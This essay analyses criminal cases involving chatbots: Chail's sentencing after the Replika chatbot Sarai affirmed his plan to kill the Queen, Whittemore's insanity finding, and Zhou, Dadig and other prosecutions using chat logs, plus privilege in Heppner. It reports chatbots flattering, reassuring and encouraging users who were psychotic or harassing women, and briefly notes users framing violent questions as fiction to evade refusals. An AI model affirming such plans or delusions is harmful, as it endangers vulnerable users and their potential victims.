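The judge took a further 12 months off counts 2 and 3 for "totality", the principle that the combined sentence for several offences must be proportionate. The three sentences run one after another, for a total of nine years (108 months).

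On count 1, the judge took only four months off the sentence for Chail's age, remorse and clean record, because Chail had intended to kill the Queen, which made the offence as serious as it could be. On the other two counts, the judge went above the usual ranges before he considered mental disorder. The ranges end at 30 months for the most serious weapon offences and 84 months for the most serious threats.

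Hilliard then took 14 months off the first count, 7 off the second and 16 off the third for mental disorder. Each reduction is about one sixth. He did not state a percentage, but the pattern suggests that he assessed Chail's culpability once and applied the result to all three counts. If every other step had stayed in proportion, the total without this reduction would have been about 131 months, so mental disorder shortened the sentence by a little under two years.

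A sixth is a modest reduction for a man who was psychotic at the time. By comparison, Chail's guilty plea reduced his sentence by a third. Hilliard was following the Sentencing Council's guideline *Sentencing offenders with mental disorders, developmental disorders, or neurological impairments*. Under it, a disorder reduces culpability only if it has "sufficient connection" with the offending. A judge must state the extent of any reduction and the reasons for it, but the guideline sets no figures. Hilliard gave reasons for finding that Chail's responsibility remained significant, but did not explain why this justified a sixth rather than, say, a quarter or a third.

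### Why Chail did not receive a hospital order

The judge could have made a hospital order, which sends an offender to hospital for treatment and includes no punishment. For a dangerous offender, a court can add a restriction order, which has no end date. The offender can then leave hospital only with the permission of the Secretary of State or, in some circumstances, a tribunal.

Hilliard chose a hybrid order under section 45A of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, which combines a prison sentence with a direction that the offender go to hospital first, under the same special restrictions. Two doctors must give evidence that the offender has a mental disorder that makes detention in hospital appropriate, and that suitable treatment is available. The hospital must also have arranged to admit him within 28 days. An offender who recovers before his release date will usually go to prison for the rest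 of the sentence.

Hilliard took several earlier appeal decisions into account, including *R v Edwards* (2018). Under that decision, a judge who thinks a hospital order may be appropriate must first consider a hybrid order, and needs "sound reasons" to impose no punishment. One such reason is that the offending was very substantially attributable to the illness. The Court of Appeal also quoted its earlier guidance that a hospital order is likely to be right if the disorder is treatable, the offender would not be dangerous after treatment, and the disorder was entirely responsible for the offending.

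Chail's disorder was treatable, and Brown thought a good long-term outcome was realistic. But the judge found that the disorder was not entirely responsible for the offences. He also could not assume that treatment would remove the danger, because Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts before becoming psychotic. The defence accepted that Chail posed a serious enough risk to justify an extended licence, a further period of supervision after the prison term.

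When Hilliard refused the hospital order, he mentioned the nature of the offences, Chail's clean record, his behaviour when unwell, his insight, his compliance with treatment, how quickly the risk could escalate and the need to protect the public. He did not say how much weight each factor carried, but he said the extent of Chail's culpability was part of the reason. The finding that the plan came first therefore limited the reduction for illness and also helped to rule out a disposal without punishment.

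The judge had sat on an appeal with the opposite result. He is one of three judges named in the case summary *Westwood, Regina v*. In 2020 the court replaced a hybrid order with a hospital order for a man convicted of manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility. According to the passage reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *R v Westwood*, it did so because his "retained responsibility" was low, he would probably need psychiatric treatment and supervision for life, and the arrangements for his release were likely to be better under a hospital order. Chail bore more responsibility, and his better prognosis made it easier to plan for a move to prison.

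The doctors expected Chail to need about 18 months of further work at Broadmoor, partly on the abuse he had suffered as a child. Hilliard thought a prison could manage his condition after that. Chail must serve half of the first two sentences and two thirds of the third, a total of 62 months, before the Parole Board can release him. If the Board does not consider release safe then, he can remain in custody for up to 16 more months, or 78 months in all. After release, he will spend five years on extended licence.

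Chail's age also mattered because courts can make hybrid orders only for offenders who were at least 21 when convicted. He was 19 at the time of the offences and turned 21 on 17 January 2023, which was 17 days before he pleaded guilty. If he had pleaded guilty before that birthday, Hilliard would have had to choose between a hospital order and an ordinary custodial sentence, from which Chail could later be transferred to hospital if he needed it.

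### Whether the chatbot's late arrival matters

Chail had a plan and a crossbow before he joined Replika, and the Broadmoor doctors believed he was already psychotic by then. His chatbot, Sarai, therefore did not start the plan or, if the doctors were right about the dates, the illness.

But Chail's psychosis also came after the plan, and it still reduced his sentence, so timing alone cannot make an influence irrelevant. The Sentencing Council's questions about an offender's capacity for judgement and rational choice better explain why the judge treated the psychosis and the chatbot's encouragement differently. Psychosis can impair both capacities, but encouragement normally does not, and a person who can reject bad advice is responsible for following it. On this reasoning, a chatbot's influence reduces blame only if it worsened a disorder or affected someone whose disorder had already made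 him less able to resist.

Brown's evidence about Chail's vulnerability to encouragement could have supported a reduction of the second kind. The judge may have thought the one-sixth reduction for mental disorder already covered this vulnerability, in which case a separate discount would have counted it twice.

Osler applies the idea of a distributed delusion to the case, which is a reason to give the chatbot more weight. Osler compares this shared thinking to a couple recalling an event, each adding details and confirming the other's version. A human confidant might have questioned Chail's beliefs or at least looked worried, but Sarai went on affirming them. If Osler is right, the plan Chail carried out in December was not simply the one he had formed at the start of the year, even though the target was the same.

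Chail speculated to Brown that he would not have gone on to commit the offences if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him the job, which gives some support to the view that his early plan was not settled. People abandon plans, and forming one in private is not a crime. Chail committed all three offences in the last weeks of 2021, when he was psychotic or becoming so. Under the guideline, judges consider an offender's abilities "at the time of the offence" and should not assume that some insight automatically makes an offender more culpable. A judge who gave these points more weight could reasonably have taken more than a sixth off the sentence.

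They are a stronger argument about the illness than about the chatbot. To show that Sarai was decisive, the defence would have needed evidence that Chail was wavering in early December and that its replies restored his resolve. He asked whether he would succeed and whether he could go early, but none of the messages the judge described shows him about to give up.

### If the plan had begun in the chat

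Hilliard's approach does not bind later judges, because it comes from a Crown Court sentencing decision. There is no sign that Chail appealed, or that a later judgment has relied on the case. The official case page, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R -v- Chail* (2023), lists only the sentencing remarks. The general approach to hybrid orders has not changed. *R v Turner* (2025) summarises an unsuccessful appeal that did not involve chatbots. A man who had killed someone with a crossbow wanted a hospital order instead of a hybrid one, and the Court of Appeal again stressed that judges should consider the hybrid order first and reflect on the importance of punishment.

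If a chatbot suggested an attack to a user with no mental disorder and no violent intentions, and he carried it out, the guideline on mental disorder would not reduce his sentence. A court would probably treat him like someone whom a friend had talked into a crime. He would be guilty, though the judge might make some allowance if he was very young or the chatbot had pressed him repeatedly.

The result could be quite different for a user who was already psychotic and formed the plan through conversations with a chatbot about his delusions. A judge could not then say that the idea came before the illness. If treatment also removed the danger, the case would be close to the one in which the Court of Appeal thought a hospital order likely to be right. The user might still bear some blame. According to the case summary in Mental Health Law Online's *ICLR R v Edwards*, offenders who would not have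 offended without their illness are not necessarily free of all responsibility.

A third user might be well when he starts using the chatbot, become psychotic over months of conversation and form his plan during that time. The psychosis could reduce his culpability whatever triggered it, but prosecutors might argue that he brought it on himself. When offenders have made a disorder worse with alcohol or drugs, the Sentencing Council tells judges to consider how far they knew this would happen. A court could ask the same about someone who kept using a chatbot after his family or doctor told him to stop. The comparison is imperfect, because most people know alcohol affects their judgement, while a user who thinks an angel is speaking to him may not understand the warning.

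In any of these cases, the chat log would show when the user first mentioned the plan, but he might have thought of it earlier. If Chail's messages to Sarai had been the only evidence, his plan would have seemed to date from December 2021, months after he applied to the Army.

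## Mental illness as excuse and as mitigation in two American cases

Mental illness completely excused the defendant in one later American case and was at most one of several reasons for a lenient plea deal in another. In Maine, a judge found Samuel Whittemore not criminally responsible for killing his wife, after experts described a manic episode and very heavy use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. In Florida, Darren Zhou pleaded guilty to threatening and stalking a former girlfriend. He had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill her, and his lawyer blamed a mental health episode. Neither case required a judge to choose between disagreeing experts, as Hilliard had to.

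### An insanity finding in Maine

Police went to a house in Readfield, Maine, at about 10 am on 19 February 2025, according to Maine State Police's *Arrest Made and Victims Identified in Readfield Homicide* (2025). They found Margaux Whittemore, 32, dead outside her parents-in-law's home and her mother-in-law, Dorothy, injured inside. Dorothy had called for help, saying her son was having a mental breakdown. Officers found him naked on the road nearby. He told them he had killed the people he loved most and was sorry, but he was also screaming, and much of what he said made no sense.

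Whittemore, 34, had never had a psychiatric diagnosis. A forensic psychologist examined him after his arrest and concluded that he was unfit to stand trial. Neither side disputed this, and Justice Michaela Murphy committed him for treatment. By 16 October he had recovered enough to take part in his defence, so the court could consider his state of mind on the day of the attack.

Melissa Jankowski, a psychologist with Maine's State Forensic Service, told the court that Whittemore had bipolar I disorder with psychotic features, a severe, lifelong illness that causes periods of mania and depression. In her opinion, he was manic and deluded when he attacked his wife and mother. April O'Grady, who testified for the defence, said Whittemore had told her that robots were taking over the earth and that his wife had become part machine.

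A belief like that could satisfy either half of the M'Naghten rule. A man who thinks he is breaking a machine does not know that he is killing a person. But Whittemore told police that he had killed his wife, so at least by then he knew what he had done. The experts addressed the other half of the rule and said he could not understand at the time that his actions were wrong. His apology to the officers does not contradict this, because he made it after the attack and was barely coherent.

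Murphy accepted the evidence and ordered Whittemore into the custody of the state health department, which will hold him in a psychiatric hospital. He can leave only when his treatment team and a judge are satisfied that he is no longer dangerous. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that relatives of Margaux Whittemore objected to the order. They wanted him to go to prison, where a murder conviction could have kept him for life. Murphy expressed sympathy but told them that the evidence and state law were clear.

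### Cause, trigger or symptom

Jankowski said Whittemore had told her he was using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day before the attack. He talked to it as if it were a companion, and it told him that he was smart, special and doing OK. She thought work stress and his focus on AI appeared to have contributed to his mental instability.

Jankowski's tentative opinion treated the chatbot, along with stress at work, as a possible trigger of an episode of bipolar disorder. She did not name it as the cause of the disorder. The Bangor Daily News summary was firmer, reporting that AI use and work stress had "combined to push" Whittemore to instability. Someone who read only that sentence could easily miss his underlying illness.

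The heavy use could also have been a symptom of mania. People in a manic episode often sleep very little, talk a great deal and spend most of the day on a single activity. Someone in that state might well talk for 14 hours to a chatbot that is always available. He might also already think himself exceptionally gifted, so being told that he was smart and special would fit that belief. Both explanations could be true. Mania may have led him to spend longer with ChatGPT, and the long sessions may then have further reduced his sleep and made the mania worse.

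The order of events would help to separate these possibilities. A sharp rise in his chatbot use while he was still sleeping and working normally would strengthen the case that the chatbot was a trigger. If his use rose only after he had stopped sleeping, the chatbot would look more like a focus for an illness that had already begun. A complete, timestamped chat log might show which came first. Jankowski's account, as the press reported it, relied on what Whittemore remembered after a psychotic episode, and Whittemore may have been wrong about both how long he used the chatbot and what it replied.

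It is also unclear whether ChatGPT ever discussed his delusions with him. The replies he described were praise and reassurance, and none concerned robots or his wife. His belief that she was part machine has an obvious connection to his talking to a machine all day, but people had delusions that a relative had changed into something else, or been replaced by an impostor, long before chatbots existed. There is therefore no good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, although it may have.

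The reassurance may have done more harm than the flattery. As Whittemore was becoming seriously ill, the chatbot he consulted for most of the day was, by his own account, telling him that he was doing OK. Sarai had similarly reassured Chail when he asked whether he was delusional. Some of Margaux Whittemore's relatives and friends told the court that Whittemore's family should have recognised his illness and got him help. The chatbot had more opportunity than anyone to detect a change in him, though only from what he typed.

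The court could make the insanity finding without settling any of this. It needed to know whether Whittemore had a mental disorder and how it had affected his understanding. He would have had the same defence if overwork alone had set off the same episode, but no insanity defence if he had spent 14 hours a day on ChatGPT without becoming psychotic.

### OpenAI's report on Darren Zhou

Zhou, 25, was an analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach. According to Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, an article based on Palm Beach Post reporting, he began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship in March 2026. His messages soon turned from the breakup to threats of rape, kidnapping and murder, and in one he wrote, "If I can't have her, no one will."

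OpenAI uses software to scan conversations and flag signs of danger to human reviewers. If a reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company reports the user to the police, according to extracts from a Washington Post investigation in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company was already promising to strengthen its referral procedure after a shooting in Canada. OpenAI will not disclose how many users it has reported.

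In May, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure about Zhou to the FBI, which notified the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. According to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), a wire story based partly on the arrest affidavit, the notice quoted Zhou's threats against the woman and her family. It also warned that he had described a plan for a murder and suicide and was tracking her schedule to know where to find her.

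Zhou had been harassing the woman for weeks, using numbers generated by phone apps to get around her attempts to block him, and on her 21st birthday he sent her threats of sexual assault. She had not gone to the police. She told investigators that she was afraid of him but hoped he would go no further, and that she still had feelings for him. Detectives compared the messages she had kept with the chat log and found details that only Zhou was likely to have known, according to Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*.

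OpenAI's report therefore alerted police to a case they probably would not have learned of otherwise, at least until Zhou did something worse. The report came after about two months of messages. Public accounts do not give the date the company's software first flagged him, which would matter in the argument over when companies should alert police.

### What the log left out

The sheriff's office received a log of Zhou's messages without any of ChatGPT's replies, according to the Palm Beach Post, which Berrien quotes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. The deputy who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts".

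Lopez writes that Zhou used ChatGPT to "orchestrate" the crimes, which suggests that it helped him. The messages quoted in the press support only the claim that he told it what he intended to do. ChatGPT may have urged him to get help, refused to discuss the subject, expressed sympathy or answered practical questions. Without ChatGPT's replies, nobody can tell whether it encouraged him or made him worse. In Chail's case, the court had both sides of the conversation.

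Whittemore's case has a similar gap. The reported evidence of what ChatGPT told him is his own recollection, passed on by an expert witness. Neither case's public record includes any of the chatbot's replies in their original wording.

A user's own messages can mislead too. Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, and he sent the woman pictures of weapons. Berrien reports that his lawyer later said he owned none. If that is true, part of what looked like preparation was invention or bluster. Evidence outside the log still supports the deputy's reading, because Zhou was following the woman's movements. He once sent her a message containing only the name of her gym while she was inside it.

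### A plea deal without a diagnosis

Zhou faced three felony charges that together carried up to 25 years in prison: making written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. On 13 August 2026, less than three months after his arrest, he pleaded guilty to all three under an agreement with prosecutors.

Judge Scott Suskauer sentenced him to eight years' probation. For the first two years Zhou must wear a GPS ankle monitor under "community control", a stricter form of supervision. Colton lists the other conditions from court records:

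- a mental health evaluation, followed by any treatment and medication it recommends
- an intervention programme for people who abuse their partners
- random drug and alcohol tests
- two DNA samples
- no weapons and no contact with the woman

The judge also withheld adjudication on all three counts. This means the court finds that the defendant committed the offence but does not formally enter a conviction, which can spare him a permanent criminal record, according to a Florida student newspaper's report on an unrelated case (University Press, 2026). Zhou has admitted three felonies but has no felony conviction for now.

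Zhou's lawyer, Steven Bell, attributed his client's actions to "a very difficult mental health episode". Bell also pointed to Zhou's clean record and honours degree, and said he was not a violent person. The accounts of the case give no diagnosis and mention no expert who examined Zhou before sentencing. Colton reports that court papers describe him as "in recovery", but does not say from what.

The court sentenced Chail after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence. In Zhou's case, the court ordered the evaluation as part of the sentence, so its findings can affect his treatment but could not have influenced the terms of the deal. Ordering the evaluation is a sensible way to reduce the risk he poses, but the judge approved the outcome without an established account of whether Zhou had a mental illness or what it was.

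Bell's description is plausible, since a man who plans a murder and suicide over the end of a short relationship may well be severely depressed. But depression of that kind would not have been enough for an insanity defence. Nothing in the reported messages suggests that Zhou had lost contact with reality. He was jealous, he knew who the woman was and what he was threatening to do, and he used disposable numbers to get past her blocks. Depression could have reduced his culpability without removing it, and the deal may have reflected this.

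It is impossible to say how much mental illness counted in Zhou's case. He also had no previous convictions, pleaded guilty quickly, and had not physically attacked the woman. According to Berrien, Suskauer said that he accepted the deal only because the woman had agreed to it. He told Zhou to "get over it and move on", which sounds more like a rebuke for bad behaviour after a breakup than a comment on an illness.

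### Excuse, mitigation and liberty

Whittemore has lost far more freedom than Zhou, even though mental illness excused Whittemore and served only as mitigation for Zhou. Whittemore is guilty of nothing but may spend the rest of his life in hospital. Zhou, who admitted three felonies, lives at home, and by late August he was asking the court to let him spend more time at a gym.

Most of this difference comes from what the two men did, since Whittemore killed his wife and Zhou was arrested before he had attacked anyone. But the law also treats illness differently in the two cases. Whittemore's disorder is the whole explanation for the killing and therefore the reason to keep him confined, so his release depends on his health. Zhou will be on probation for eight years whatever the result of his evaluation, though he will have to accept treatment during that time if he is found to have a serious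 illness.

Heavy chatbot use could therefore count against a defendant who relies on an insanity defence. If doctors believe that long sessions with ChatGPT helped bring on Whittemore's mania, they will presumably want to know, before they recommend his release, whether he can stay away from it. Neither the order as reported nor the published conditions of Zhou's probation restrict chatbot use.

### Why later courts will learn little from them

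Zhou and the prosecutors negotiated his sentence. A defendant in Florida can plead guilty and leave the sentence to the judge, or plead on terms agreed with the prosecution. If the terms are agreed, the judge has to decide whether they are acceptable. He does not have to work out the sentence step by step, as Hilliard did for Chail, or state how many years he took off for illness. Both sides can also agree on eight years' probation for different reasons, and the agreement would look the same. The prosecutors, for example, may have cared most about the woman's wishes and the defence about Zhou's health.

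Zhou's guilty plea also did not settle any question about threats made to a chatbot. Zhou had threatened the woman directly, and she had kept the evidence. A man who typed the same words to ChatGPT but never contacted his former girlfriend could argue that he had threatened nobody.

Whittemore's case involved expert evidence in open court. Prosecutors in Maine sometimes agree to an insanity plea, as they did in the case of Justin Butterfield, who had killed his brother (Maine Public, *Poland man found not criminally responsible by reason of insanity*, 2024). Reports of Whittemore's hearing do not mention a formal agreement. But the state's psychologist and the defence's expert both described him as psychotic at the time, and the press reported objections only from the victim's family, who were not a party to the case.

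Since the experts agreed about the illness, neither side had much reason to question Jankowski's remark about AI. A prosecutor who wanted a murder conviction would have asked how she knew that ChatGPT had contributed, whether she had read the conversations, and whether mania explained the 14 hours just as well. He might also have argued that Whittemore had brought the episode on himself. Jankowski's answers could have been useful to other experts, and the judge might have had to rule on them. A later defendant can point out that a state psychologist once linked heavy chatbot use to a psychotic episode, but cannot cite a judge's finding that the link was real.

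American courts usually set rules that bind other judges by deciding appeals, and people who get the result they asked for seldom appeal. Chail's sentence does not bind other judges either, but Hilliard's published reasons give them far more reasoning to consider.

Many other cases probably leave even less of a public record. According to Slashdot, The Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in only 12 court cases over two years and noted that police do not have to present in court all the evidence they obtain. If a defendant pleads guilty because of a log, it may never be read out in court.

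## Chat logs as prosecution evidence: Rinderknecht, Dadig and a Massachusetts teenager

Prosecutors in Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and Massachusetts have cited defendants' use of ChatGPT as evidence of what they wanted or intended. They did not have to prove that the chatbot influenced anyone. The material in these three cases needs much more interpretation than Zhou's clear threats to kill a named woman, because it includes a picture, a question about cigarettes, advice on finding a wife and some stories.

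### A picture and a question before the Palisades Fire

Jonathan Rinderknecht stood trial twice in federal court, accused of starting a fire in the hills above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters put it out, but investigators believe it smouldered underground and flared up six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. The first trial ended in June 2026 without a verdict. *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reported that ten of the twelve jurors favoured acquittal. A second jury convicted him on 20 November, according to LAist's *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026).

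The criminal complaint of October 2025 described several things Rinderknecht had typed into ChatGPT. In July 2024 he asked for a dystopian painting in which people fled a burning forest and a crowd of the poor pressed against a gate while the rich watched and laughed. Later that year he told the chatbot that he had burned a Bible and felt liberated. On the night of the fire, around the time he was calling 911, he asked whether a person is at fault if his cigarettes start a fire, and ChatGPT answered yes.

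The picture could help to show a motive, because it combines fire with resentment of the rich and the real fire broke out above one of the wealthiest parts of Los Angeles. But it is weak evidence that he lit the fire. More than 800 million people use one prominent AI platform each week, according to an estimate quoted in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a New York ruling on whether chatbot conversations are privileged. If only one in ten thousand of those users asked for a picture of something burning, that would be 80,000 people, almost none of them arsonists. The message about the Bible may also turn jurors against him without helping them much to decide whether he started the fire. Federal judges can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

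The question about cigarettes is much better evidence because Rinderknecht asked it during the fire, which suggests that he was thinking about blame before anyone had accused him. According to the complaint, he was trying to create evidence of a more innocent explanation. That inference assumes a lot about his intent, though the complaint also alleges that he recorded his phone's screen while trying to reach 911. A frightened person who had dropped a cigarette could equally have asked the same question. The difference matters because the federal arson statute requires malice, and an ordinary accident is not enough. Since the wording fits both explanations, a jury would have to choose between them using other evidence, such as where he was and what he did next.

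It is unclear whether the second jury saw the same ChatGPT material as the first. American jurors do not give reasons for a verdict, so we cannot tell from the conviction how much the material influenced them. Most members of the first jury were willing to acquit despite whatever ChatGPT material they saw.

### Brett Dadig and the advice he described

A federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig, 31, in December 2025 on 14 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. He ran a podcast, largely about women and his search for a wife, and harassed 11 women in five states. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania said in *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*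 (2025) that he had relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms.

The indictment names the chatbot as ChatGPT and quotes it at some length. *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* (Ward, 2025) reports that the chatbot told Dadig that God's plan for him was to build a "platform", and that his "haters" were sharpening him. It also said that his future wife would be fit and that he might meet her at a boutique gym. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* also quotes the chatbot telling him that people were organising around his name, "which is the definition of relevance", and that his job was to keep broadcasting every story and post so that his future wife would recognise him.

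Prosecutors took much of this from Dadig himself, who called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast. Quotations from the podcast are Dadig's version of the chatbot's replies. He chose them for an audience, and prosecutors then chose among them. He may have quoted accurately, but he had a reason to repeat flattering replies and leave out any in which the chatbot told him to stop.

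The quotations also support less than some summaries suggest. Ward's article begins by reporting Dadig's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue the harassment. In the replies that Ward and Court Watch reproduce, it encouraged him to continue the podcast, to keep messaging women and to go to places where the "wife type" gathers. None of those replies tells him to threaten or follow anyone. How bad the advice was depends on what he had told the chatbot, which the published quotations do not show. Suggesting a gym to a lonely man is ordinary, but it would be appalling if he had just explained that several gyms had banned him and a woman had obtained a protection order.

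The prosecution had to prove that Dadig intended to harass or intimidate, but not that a chatbot had encouraged him. The remarks about "haters" helped to prove intent because they showed that he knew people objected to what he was doing and saw their anger as a source of money and attention. The indictment also states that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior", a claim about his state of mind that a defence lawyer seeking a lighter sentence might also have made. An editorial in TribLive, the Pittsburgh news site that published Ward's report, pointed out that prosecutors had raised the subject before Dadig had put forward any defence.

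Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). TribLive reported that his lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, told the judge at that hearing that Dadig had bipolar disorder and had been in hospital three times in Florida the previous autumn. Capozzi said that Dadig had been severely depressed for much of 2024 and had then become manic, with heavy spending, compulsive travel and grandiose thinking. If so, a psychiatrist might see the conversations about God's plan as signs of mania. The prosecution had used them to explain his motive, and both interpretations could be true, since a manic man can also want an audience.

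The sentencing guideline range was 41 to 51 months in prison. In October 2026 Judge Marilyn Horan sentenced Dadig to nearly four years and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The report mentions neither the chatbot nor his illness. Because the sentence fell within the guideline range, neither seems to have changed it very much. Dadig pleaded guilty, so the prosecution never had to prove to a jury that ChatGPT had given the responses he claimed.

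### When a story is evidence of a plan

In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a 17-year-old from Acton with murdering his mother and younger brother. They say he had earlier used ChatGPT to write stories about the deaths of his family (IBTimes UK, 2026). The charges remain allegations, and the authorities have not concluded that AI caused the crime. The stories might help to show that he was the killer or that the killings were premeditated, which is one route to a conviction for first-degree murder in Massachusetts.

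Fiction is difficult evidence because very few of the many people who write about killing ever kill anyone. But after a family has died, a story about a family's death can look like a plan, even if it would have worried nobody before. American courts have dealt with this problem for years in cases that didn't involve chatbots. In *State v. Skinner* (2014), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that jurors in an attempted murder trial should not have heard violent rap lyrics the defendant had written before the shooting. To admit such lyrics, the court required a strong connection between specific details in them and the circumstances of the crime.

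The evidence in *United States v. Valle*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015, was even closer to a chat log. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had talked with strangers online about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed, because the conversations that prosecutors called real plans looked much like the ones they accepted were fantasy. The supposed dates for kidnappings also passed without anyone acting. Valle had used real women's names and photographs, so realistic detail is not always enough to prove a real plan.

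Neither decision binds a Massachusetts court, but both suggest what to look for in the Acton stories. A story is strong evidence if it matches the crime in a way that chance would not easily explain, such as an unusual sequence of events or a particular date, but not if it merely describes a family dying. Conduct outside the story matters even more. Chail used an app built for make-believe to tell Sarai he was an assassin, and his messages might have passed for a Star Wars fantasy if he had done nothing else, but he had also bought a crossbow.

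A story written with a chatbot also raises the question of who wrote which parts. Unlike a teenager writing in a notebook, who chooses every detail, a ChatGPT user can type one sentence and get back a thousand words, including a weapon, a motive and an ending he never asked for. If one of those details later matches the crime, it may have come from the program, though he could still have read and adopted it. Prosecutors should separate the user's prompts from the replies before they tell a jury that a story reveals his intentions. They can do this easily with a complete log, but not with only a copy of the finished story.

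Conversely, the fictional form may be part of a plan. Chatbots often refuse direct questions about violence, and some users try to get around this by presenting the question as research for a novel. Possible signs in a log are that the characters disappear after the first few messages and the questions become more practical, or that the user never seems interested in the plot. An examiner could also compare the stories with the defendant's other writing. A murder story would mean less from a defendant who had written horror for years than from one who had never written fiction.

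### How police obtain logs and prove whose they are

Police can find chat logs by searching the user's phone or computer, which normally requires a warrant in the United States. They can also serve a warrant on the company that runs the chatbot. A company may disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency, as OpenAI did with Zhou. Investigators could learn about some of Dadig's chatbot conversations by listening to his podcast.

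What a chat log contains depends on its source. A company's records may include times, account details and conversations that the user thought he had deleted, if the company still holds them. A screenshot shows only what someone chose to capture, and is easy to fake. ChatGPT users can also edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply, and the conversation then continues from the new version. A printout of the final conversation may therefore leave out replies that the user rejected before he got the one he wanted. Those rejected replies could be the most useful evidence of whether he was looking for advice or approval.

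Before jurors see a log in a federal trial, the prosecution must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the prosecution says it is. This standard is low, and a written certificate from the company or from the technician who copied the device can supply much of the evidence. The certificate shows that the messages came from a particular account, but someone other than the defendant may have been using it. The content of the messages often settles who wrote them, as it did when detectives compared Zhou's log with the messages his former girlfriend had kept.

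The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, rarely keeps a chat log out of evidence. Prosecutors may use a defendant's own words against him. The federal rule covers statements by a person, which a chatbot is not, and prosecutors usually offer its replies to explain the messages around them or to show their effect on the user. A reply praising a plan is therefore evidence that the user received praise, but poor evidence that anything in the reply is true. Sarai's guess that the Queen would be at a castle mattered only because Chail took notice of it.

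A defendant who thinks the prosecution has quoted him selectively can ask the judge, under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, to admit any other part of the conversation, or any related statement, that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. This helps only if the rest still exists and his lawyers can get it. The sheriff's office in Florida had a log without ChatGPT's replies, and nobody could have recovered them by typing Zhou's messages into ChatGPT again, because the program can answer the same message differently each time and companies keep changing the models.

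### Whether the conversations are privileged

Some conversations stay out of court because the law treats them as privileged. The leading decision on privilege and chatbots comes from a fraud case with no violence and no suggestion of mental illness. Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with cheating investors out of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about thirty-one documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Claude to outline his possible defences and then sent the results to his lawyers.

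Heppner's lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in February 2026, in what he believed was the first American ruling on the question. He thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. He also found that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' messages, train its models on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged.

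Judge Rakoff thought the remaining question, whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, was closer. Heppner said he had used Claude to talk to his lawyers, but they had not told him to. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an accountant or other expert sometimes does. He also noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, citing an answer it gave when prosecutors asked. That answer is a good guide to how Claude usually responds to a direct question, but it does not show what Claude told Heppner during a long discussion of his defence. This made little difference to the decision, because the judge had other grounds for it.

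Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine's purpose is to protect a lawyer's thinking, and that Heppner had acted on his own. He openly disagreed with an earlier decision by a magistrate judge in the same district. A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in a civil case, protecting work that a litigant had prepared with AI. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* identifies the case as *Warner v. Gilbarco*, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the litigant was representing herself and had used ChatGPT. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's thinking herself, and the federal rule for civil cases expressly covers documents prepared by a party.

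Legal commentators disagree about whether Rakoff was right. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. On their reading, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. Their concern has some basis, since Rakoff wrote in a footnote that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result, arguing that someone using a chatbot is talking to a third party. Rakoff's confidentiality argument seems his weakest. Email companies also store messages and may have to disclose them, yet clients email their lawyers every day without losing the privilege.

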